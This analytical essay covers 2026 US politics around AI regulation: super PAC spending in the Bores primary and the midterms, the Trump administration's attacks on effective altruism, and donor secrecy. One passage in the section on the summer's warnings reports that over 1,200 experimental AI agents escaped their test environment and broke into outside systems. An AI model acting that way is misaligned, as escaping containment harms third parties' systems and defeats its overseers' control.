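Much of that money seems to have achieved little. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead. His supporters reported about three-quarters of their spending after 4 June, including newspaper advertisements and a billboard on a truck. He lost by four points. The late spending produced no visible gain, though it may have prevented a worse defeat, since Leading the Future also spent about $4 million in those weeks.

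His opponents argued that the money made him look bought. Fortune (2026) reported that at a debate in June, Lasher told voters that Bores was leaving out Anthropic and "a crypto billionaire who is spending $3.5 million to send him to Congress". Schlossberg described the race as a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The accusation was easy to make because the largest committee supporting Bores got most of its money from a nonprofit that does not name its donors. No published poll shows how many voters it persuaded. A billionaire, Bloomberg, also supported Lasher, but New Yorkers had known Bloomberg for decades and had elected him mayor three times.

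Local politics explains the result better. Lasher was the favourite before either AI network had bought an advertisement, and the retiring congressman, the governor and a former mayor backed him. A LessWrong commenter who had talked to voters in the district wrote that Bores did best in its more progressive precincts, but that too few of the younger voters he needed turned out. AI was probably not most voters' main concern either. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although no other issue had gained importance as fast.

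The election was also a poor test of whether voters want AI regulation, because both leading candidates supported it. Lasher backed a national moratorium on building data centres, limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and insurance for workers' wages. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was very good on AI too and that "We win either way." If so, Public First's network spent $15 million on a choice between two candidates it found acceptable. But Bores had made AI safety his main subject and might have led on it in Congress, while Lasher might only vote the way the network wanted.

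### Whether the attack deterred anyone

Leading the Future meant its campaign as a warning to other politicians, so the campaign's success depends on what they concluded from it. The group's statement on election night did not mention Bores. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, a person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to attack anyone else in the same way. Think Big's later spending was consistent with this. By 1 December it had spent money on 16 other Democrats, all in support.

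Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who was about to join OpenAI, thought it was not crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. He suggested that Lasher, with his data-centre moratorium, might be worse for the industry.

Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money AI safety could raise. A week after the vote, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed such claims as spin. He said Public First had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, but it could not.

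Both networks were also sending a message to legislators, as Kovacevich told Rogelberg. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help. The Bores race made both the threat and the promise believable, but the help is harder to repeat because donors concentrated more than $20 million on one candidate whom the industry had made famous. A state legislator who writes the next AI bill cannot count on the same help, and there is no way to count the legislators who decided not to write one after seeing the race.

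## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

While Leading the Future was attacking one state legislator, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that some of the legislator's donors belonged to. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted a slogan against effective altruism, and a memo that circulated in the White House portrayed the movement as a fringe cult. The attacks drew on an argument that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had made ten months earlier.

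### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of organisations that he said EA billionaires had paid to spread fear. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt lists hundreds of them and traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. She estimates that such donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, and says Open Philanthropy gave by far the most.

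The total is plausible, since Open Philanthropy alone committed more than $500 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025. Sacks had much weaker evidence that the money had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect opinions of AI, including press freedom.

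If donors had shaped American opinion, Americans would probably also fear what the donors fear. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in the 2025 Seismic survey, which supports his claim. Open Philanthropy answered that it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

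### Divisions inside the administration

Sacks left his White House role in March 2026 but kept direct access to Trump and became co-chair of the president's science council, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). That month he also shared The Dossier's essay attacking Humans First. The Dossier says Elon Musk amplified Sacks's post within hours and called the information "troubling".

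Other senior officials were becoming worried about AI. The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, feared that adversaries could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to attack banks and government agencies. Wiles and Bessent were reacting to what the models could already do, so Sacks could hardly blame their concern on donors. Officials drafted an order under which the government would see the most powerful models 90 days before release. Sacks persuaded Trump to delay it, and the version Trump signed in June shortened the period to at most 30 days.

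The Defense Department had a separate dispute with Anthropic about seven months before the September campaign. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access to the company's models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces his response, which accused Anthropic of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism".

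### The summer's warnings

On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environment and broken into outside systems. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, reports that 1,300 people signed it. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Three days later Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk endorsed it within hours.

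These warnings were harder to dismiss than a think tank's report because they came from people who built the technology and would lose money if its development slowed. Basu reported that Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* spent much of their next episode presenting the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

### Slogans and a memo

On 14 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, interrupted a live interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told him. "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Trump also wrote on Truth Social that the people who warned about AI and data centres were the same people who had warned about climate change, and hinted that they were working for someone hostile to American interests.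 He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

The Defense Department attacked effective altruism by name, which Trump's posts did not do. @DoWCTO, the X account of the Pentagon's technology chief, posted the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. It also shared a Fox News interview in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described a wider effort by the administration to present effective altruists as the enemy. At least part of that campaign came from the Defense Department, which had been fighting Anthropic since February.

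The administration's allies outside government joined the campaign. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

In the week of 21 September a memo against effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House, though news reports have since called it a White House memo. It alleged that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the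 people who had built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". It also mentioned abortion, veganism, legal protections for digital minds and Bankman-Fried, without directly linking the first three to Dario Amodei.

Many of the ties are real, as the record of Anthropic's early staff and investors shows. The memo's summary of the philosophy is less accurate, because effective altruists give foreigners and fellow citizens equal weight, though many people reject that view too. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a July essay in Compact, argues that people are right to care more for their own children than for strangers, and that effective altruists treat this preference as a defect. A reader can agree with the essay and still think AI is dangerous and want to avoid a disaster that would kill both family and strangers.

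The campaign's supporters had economic and political aims beyond the argument about ethics. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the administration feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies had pushed up. Attacking an unfamiliar movement was a way to discredit public anxiety before Congress turned it into law. Amodei was a convenient target because Trump's circle already disliked him. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between him and the president because, as one told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird".

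The attacks probably did not reassure anyone about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini adds that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, but so much else happened that month, including Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, that the campaign's effect is impossible to isolate. Basu found that people inside the AI companies feared the public would come to interpret any warning about catastrophe as opposition to Trump.

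### Trump's change of tone

Trump soon moved away from simple denial. Less than a week after the "hoax" remark, he said he would appoint an AI czar, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

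He had thus accepted that AI carried risks, but not the rules that safety groups wanted. The softer tone did not clearly extend to effective altruists, who still faced "bitter criticism" from the administration when AFP wrote about them on 9 November.

### The charge of coordination

In October The Stanford Review published a more detailed version of Sacks's general accusation, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the summer's events to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Most of its evidence consists of jobs, donations, friendships and Forum accounts.

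| Event | Main ties documented | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI bills, 23 July | Anthropic ranks among the top two sources of donations to both sponsors, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | Obernolte had published a draft of his bill in June, before OpenAI disclosed the incident |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped organise it. Encode has money from Tallinn's fund, and a leader of Guidelight used to work at Longview | No document shows that a funder asked for the letter |
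| Report on the Hugging Face incident, 26 August | Its authors, at the research groups METR and Redwood Research, had worked for or with EA organisations | The Review identifies no error in the report's 91 pages |
| Coxon's resignation, 9 September | The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before his first post, and Encode's general counsel shared the post within 15 minutes | Planned publicity for one resignation does not show a plan for the whole summer |

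The details about Coxon are the best evidence of planning. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet his thread reached 175 million views, and 27 members of Congress shared it. He had clearly arranged the interview in advance, and some allies probably knew what was coming. People who resign in protest often make such arrangements, because they get one chance at the public's attention. But the organisers of a campaign presented as spontaneous would have reason to hide them, so it was fair to report them.

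Other links are much weaker. The Review mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but the fund's staff resigned in 2022, before Page Hedley of Guidelight worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025. It treats donations from Anthropic as a link between Lieu and Obernolte, although Lieu and his colleagues rejected Obernolte's draft in June. The Review also says that Anthropic provides most of Public First's money, but Anthropic's two gifts come to less than half of what the group had raised by the summer. It also lists some researchers' marriages and former partners.

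In a field this small, an investigator could find similar ties around almost any event, because most experienced AI safety researchers have worked for, taken money from or lived with someone connected to effective altruism. Such ties are a good reason to ask whether METR and Redwood were independent enough to investigate the incident. To show that someone directed the campaign, the Review would need instructions from a funder, a shared plan or messages between the groups, and it published none. Its theory also does not easily explain why Musk endorsed Amodei's essay a few months after helping spread The Dossier's attack on effective altruists.

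Advocates did prepare to use a crisis. Jason Green-Lowe wrote openly in 2025 that he wanted a bill and trusted contacts ready for a "warning shot". Such preparation is normal in politics and does not make the crisis false. The Review itself calls the Hugging Face break-in a "standalone cybersecurity incident" and does not accuse effective altruists of causing it. The article ends by questioning the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they might be. It includes no reply from any of the people or organisations it names.

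Critics have a better case against the protest group Irreplaceable. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported in September that one of Irreplaceable's strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said the group originated there. Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week and did not name its donors. The Center for AI Safety had also helped start Humans First, so it had links to both a conservative campaign and a mostly progressive one. The students who walked out in October had their own reasons to protest, but the group's website did not show who was paying the organisers.

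AI's supporters have used hidden campaigns too. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most disclosed no payment. One post with a disclosure mentioned Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. In June, Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* had linked Leading the Future to meme accounts. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", regularly argued with a supposed AI sceptic called "Jonathan Doomer", and both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

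Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, and its evidence of payment is partly circumstantial. That evidence deserves the same scrutiny as the Stanford Review's. But undisclosed payment for specific posts would be much closer to manufactured opinion than a shared employer or an old Forum account.

### Hostility from the left

Some harsh critics of the movement have no sympathy for Trump either. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an article in the left-wing New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the philosophy because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. On this view, billionaires who claim to know how to do the most good have an excuse for keeping their money and the power to decide how to spend it. Gyauch-Lewis also mocks the administration as an enemy of both effectiveness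 and altruism.

The memo and the New Republic article give opposite accounts of effective altruists. The memo says they neglect Americans for the sake of foreigners and shrimp, while the article says they use fine principles to serve themselves. The left's criticism is about who should hold power. Effective altruists cannot answer it by pointing to lives saved, because a donor can save many lives and still have too much influence over government. It is also the criticism most relevant to AI policy, because one couple has funded so much of the field.

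Some Democrats object for reasons closer to Sacks's. One Democratic donor, a technology entrepreneur, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and their claims about AI safety were "bullshit". The donor has money in an AI company and therefore a financial interest in the dispute, as do many of the investors around Trump.

### How effective altruists answered

The movement had few people ready to respond, because the Centre for Effective Altruism had struggled to hire communications staff. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that having no spokesperson was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

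Zachary Robinson, the centre's chief executive, decided to explain the movement more openly. He told AFP, in an article published by Khaleej Times, that the scrutiny was an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now". He accepted some blame for misunderstandings, saying that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith and that it could better explain how it handles hard choices. He thought the movement was recovering, and cited attendance at its New York conference in October.

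Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired the movement's founders, was more combative. He wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the Spanish version of his Project Syndicate column, that he had first taken the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. He also cited GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion donors have given to the organisations it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

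That record is good evidence against the charge that the movement is a cult with no interest in living people. But it doesn't help a voter decide whether AI is dangerous, and it may confirm the memo's complaint about foreigners. Robinson's approach is also limited, because better explanations may win over people who are puzzled but probably not Sacks, who has followed the subject for years and is unlikely to have misunderstood it.

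### Whether years of caution made a difference

Effective altruists had stayed out of party politics partly to avoid attacks like these. In 2022, after more than a decade of caution, they had no organised opposition, but they also had little influence over laws that anyone wanted to stop. Republicans began to investigate after experts from the network helped with Biden's executive order, and they also scrutinised the bipartisan Horizon fellowships.

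The 2026 election spending is unlikely to be what first provoked the administration, although critics of open politics could blame it. Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" three months before Public First's network spent anything on Alex Bores. Hegseth's complaint was about military contracts, and the September attacks began within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The spending may have added to the hostility, and Bankman-Fried's earlier donations had already given Republicans a reason for suspicion.

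Caution did make the movement easier to caricature. Few Americans had heard of it, so officials could define it for them, and almost no prominent Republican was willing to defend it. But Republican allies would not have guaranteed protection. Humans First had a veteran Trump organiser among its leaders, yet Sacks still attacked the group and conservative outlets later disowned it.

The memo suggests that staying neutral could have protected the movement only to a limited extent. The passages that Curi and Caputo describe rely on the movement's views about animals, foreigners and digital minds, and on Amodei's family and friends. Those views and relationships would have existed even if no effective altruist had ever given money to a candidate.

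## The November 2026 elections and the party divide over AI

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, gaining at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Super PACs for and against AI regulation both backed candidates. Most of the Democrats backed by the main pro-regulation network won and most of the Republicans lost, as one would expect in a strong Democratic year regardless of their views on AI. Voters in both parties worried about AI, but very few called it the most important issue in their vote.

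### How much the AI groups spent

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million, and groups aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million. Gage took the figures from a tracker run by Transformer (2026), which calls the two camps "pro-safety" and "pro-innovation". The "pro-safety" total includes groups that have little to do with the AI safety movement, including one that draws on teachers' unions.

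The industry's figure is probably too low. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries alone, according to TechCrunch's numbers in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group then spent about $10 million on the general election. The tracker seems to have lagged, since it showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network in South Carolina's Senate race when the press had already counted $4.8 million. Stan also cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

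NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives larger totals for the two main networks: more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These totals probably include costs that the trackers leave out. The camp that favours regulation spent more on every count that separates the two, by about 17% to 59%.

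These sums are small compared with what other technology donors spent. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million. According to filings in early December, Elon Musk donated $486 million, nearly seven times the tracker's total for all the AI groups. Committees had until 3 December to report their activity around election day, so the AI total may still rise.

Most of the AI money went to primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores's race in New York. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Brad Carson of Public First had told CNBC in the summer that his group would spend in 50 to 60 races, but it backed 17 candidates for Congress.

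Leading the Future could have spent much more. It had $34 million in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and still had just over $20 million after the vote. But some of its donors had lost enthusiasm. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many of the company's employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group in mid-October. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

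Few voters could have learned much about AI from the advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network also promoted candidates with advertisements about subjects other than AI. One, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), used praise from President Trump to promote Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First backed. Both networks appealed to voters' existing party loyalties. Such advertisements may win a legislator's gratitude, but they give voters no reason to think about AI regulation, and they add to the hostility between the parties.

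Candidates do not always side with the groups that fund them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, but Donalds then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. McAdams, one of the group's main beneficiaries, now calls for federal guardrails.

### Who won

These are the main general-election races that Gage describes:

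| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's Democratic arm | Backed Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener | All won |
| Public First's Republican arm | Backed Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer and Pete Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future | Backed Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout in competitive races | All lost |
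| Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group | Backed Susan Collins, Mike Rogers and Ashley Hinson for the Senate | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Jon Husted, Flint, Jay Feely, Buckhout and Jimmy Gomez | All lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan | All lost |

Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in uncalled races when NDTV Profit published its count. Leading the Future did better because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats, many of whom had said little about AI.

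Public First gained two legislators who know AI policy well. Wiener wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Rutinel worked on AI laws in Colorado and made that record central to his campaign. Public First also spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee of North Carolina win a close primary in March. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC supported her in 2022.

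Carson and his Republican partner, Chris Stewart, wanted champions in both parties and were willing to back Republicans against Democrats to get them. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Singer, while Leading the Future had spent more than $300,000 in the primary on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. One reader of Transformer complained that Public First was funding Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety, and turning the left against it by intervening in contested Democratic primaries. A network that works with both parties can expect this complaint from each of them. After November, the network also has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it spent money to elect.

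The two groups at the bottom of the table, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had no such ambition. Gage calls them "AI populists" because they think the main problem is who controls AI, more than the technology itself. They want to make the industry's money a political liability and make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, is one of Tomorrow Together's leaders. Guardrails Alliance gets money from unions and AI company employees. Between them, the two groups opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans. Their targets add up to 11 because both groups opposed Husted.

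Effective altruists who favoured neutrality hoped to keep AI from becoming a party issue by not taking sides themselves. The 2026 campaign made this less plausible, because other groups that wanted AI regulation attacked Republicans over it, and a journalist's tracker counted their spending as "pro-safety". A Republican who saw that label might not distinguish a union-backed group that attacked Republicans from a group that had just spent money supporting them.

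### Why the wave hides the effect of the money

Democrats had large advantages unrelated to AI. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats for the House. Most voters nationally thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far and military action against Iran had been wrong. Trump's approval was 38% in CNN's exit poll, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026).

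A national swing this large can hide whether campaign spending worked. Only two of the 40 candidates Musk backed with at least $100,000 won, though his donations included at least $215 million to support a single Republican Senate candidate in Texas. Musk was on the losing side of the swing, so these results don't show that his spending drove voters away. Similarly, Public First's help may have improved the campaigns of the Republicans it backed who lost, and the Democrats it backed who won might have won without it.

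The populists' perfect record is also limited evidence that their advertisements worked. If, for example, each of the nine Republicans they opposed already had an 80% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time without the advertisements. With a 90% chance each, the figure would be about 39%. Both figures would be higher in practice, because a national swing moves all the races together.

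Jimmy Gomez's defeat is a better test of whether the money mattered, because he is a Democrat and the swing against Republicans cannot explain his loss. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing him and Flint, and another $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him in Los Angeles. Leading the Future's Democratic arm had endorsed Gomez without giving him money, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* The money may have contributed to his defeat, but one race is little evidence, and his constituents may have had other reasons to replace him.

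Political groups also choose their races, which makes the results harder to interpret. Leading the Future's allies put money into South Carolina in the last weeks because Graham was already in trouble, in a state Trump had won by 18 points. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". Graham's loss embarrassed the industry, but because she was in trouble before the allies stepped in, her defeat is weak evidence on whether AI money repels voters. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing funded races with unfunded ones that were equally close beforehand, and the AI groups entered too few close races in the autumn to give a precise answer.

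### Donors whose names the public cannot see

Critics of Public First have a stronger case against its secrecy than against its results. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, does not name its donors. When it gives money to its super PACs, the public learns only the nonprofit's name.

Transformer worked out that Public First Action had undisclosed donors besides Anthropic, then the nonprofit's only publicly known donor. Anthropic had given $20 million but barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. Public First Action had nevertheless sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors. Transformer found this secrecy hard to reconcile with the group's list of priorities, which puts "Accountability and Transparency" first.

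By September, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's second gift came with the same restriction, so the company can truthfully say that its corporate money did not buy campaign advertisements. But this also means that all the money Public First Action gave its super PACs came from other donors, so the anonymous donors matter more to the elections than Anthropic does, even though Anthropic gets more attention.

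Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was amplifying the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". In September he told The New Republic that the subject was too important for a few billionaires to decide. He did not explain in either statement why the donors should be anonymous.

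Donors who gave directly to the super PACs appear in public records. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company. Transformer found that the early named donors came from Anthropic, effective altruism and the AI safety community around San Francisco. The largest of these early donors was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep some donors private "seems pretty standard", and that he had given to counteract the industry's political spending.

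Cohen is right that the practice is common. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, told the Los Angeles Times that it had become "very normalized". Donors may also have sensible reasons for privacy, since someone can lose a government job over a political gift. But a movement that asks AI companies to disclose unwelcome facts about their products is easy to criticize when it keeps its own funding secret.

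Transformer thought Leading the Future compared well on donor disclosure because the super PAC named all its donors, though its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, probably had undisclosed ones. But by the autumn, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny relayed, Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

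Campaigners for limits on political money disagree about whether to treat the two sides alike. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the same category. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits that hide their donors, and argues that such money decides which candidates can compete and what they do in office. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that he would prefer none of these committees to exist, but since the Supreme Court will not allow that, he would rather have some money on the side of regulation.

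Public First Action could have avoided much of the dispute by naming the donors who paid for its election work. It would have had to admit that some were effective altruists, but opponents already assume this. Because the donors are secret, opponents can also claim that Anthropic paid for everything, and the group cannot fully disprove this without disclosing its finances.

### Leicht's case for many organisations

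Many of Anthropic's employees care about AI safety, and far more money may arrive before the next election, once they can sell most of their shares. In *The Flood*, written in the summer, Leicht welcomes the money but fears the field cannot use it well.

Leicht expects an employee with several million dollars and no political experience to look for an advocacy group with credible staff, a reputable super PAC and contacts in Congress. Only a handful qualify, and he thinks most of them follow the same strategy. He writes that Anthropic had few options when it wanted a group to fund. The organisations that receive the first large gifts then gain staff, connections and a record of success, which bring them more gifts. They also acquire allies and commitments that make it hard to change course. He fears that champions of AI safety will end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

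New donors who disagree with that strategy have two bad options. They can give to the existing groups anyway, making one political bet so large and visible that it provokes a backlash, or they can withhold money from a cause they generally support. Leicht also worries that many positions held by people in San Francisco may have no advocate in Washington to argue for them and no candidate to adopt them. A donor then funds the nearest available person, who pursues the nearest available policy, and each step moves further from what the donor wanted.

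He proposes that donors build several organisations now, with different politics and different ideas about which bargains to accept, so that no single mistake could discredit the cause. Some could talk to Republicans, and some to Democrats who dislike the present coalition. He hopes their money could help presidential candidates in 2028 find language and policies on AI safety, and keep both parties' primaries from turning into a contest in populism.

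The midterms give some support to this view. By the tracker's total, nearly a third of what the two main networks spent on the primaries and the general election went to one House primary, which the pro-regulation side lost. Most of the winning candidates Public First backed were Democrats. An organisation with deeper roots in the Republican Party might have found better Republican candidates, or candidates in safer seats.

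But more organisations will not necessarily disagree in useful ways. The pro-regulation camp already had at least five super PACs or networks in 2026, and the two that differed most from Public First were more partisan than it was. New groups will recruit from the same circles, which include few conservatives, unless donors deliberately look elsewhere. Groups can also undercut each other. If one accepts a compromise on state laws while another runs advertisements against it, a legislator may doubt that anyone can deliver the movement's support. Leicht would accept that risk because he thinks a politician who tries something new should have at least one safety group to turn to.

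His plan would also make secrecy more damaging, because twenty organisations with one hidden set of donors would look like the coordinated network that David Sacks and The Stanford Review have described. Spreading the money among many groups protects the cause only if the groups are independent and can show it.

### Worry about AI crosses party lines

People who are equally worried about AI can trust different parties to deal with it and vote for unrelated reasons. Polls have shown quite different levels of partisanship depending on whether they measured worry, trust or voting priorities.

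In a Pew Research Center poll released in November 2025, a year before the election, nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Two months earlier, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. A majority that large must include many people in both parties.

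Worry about AI remained widespread through 2026. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans said in October that AI was developing too fast. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. These pollsters asked different questions of different groups, so their results do not form a trend, but they show that a majority was worried both before and after the administration began its campaign against "doomers".

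State results suggest that the parties may have moved slightly apart by November, with Republicans somewhat less worried about AI than Democrats. Cato Institute (2026) reports that majorities of voters in Ohio (58%), Texas (56%) and Mississippi (55%) thought AI would hurt society. All three states voted for Trump in 2024, and all three figures are below the national two-thirds, though states also differ in ways other than party.

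Votes on data centres support the same conclusion. Restrictions won in 40 of 41 local votes across ten states, about half of them in Ohio. The measures ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval. They carried no party label, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans, like most voters generally, opposed having a new data centre in their area. The results are stronger evidence of opposition to data centres than of support for AI safety laws, because someone who votes against a noisy building that uses a lot of electricity may have no opinion on audits of AI models.

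### Trust in the parties

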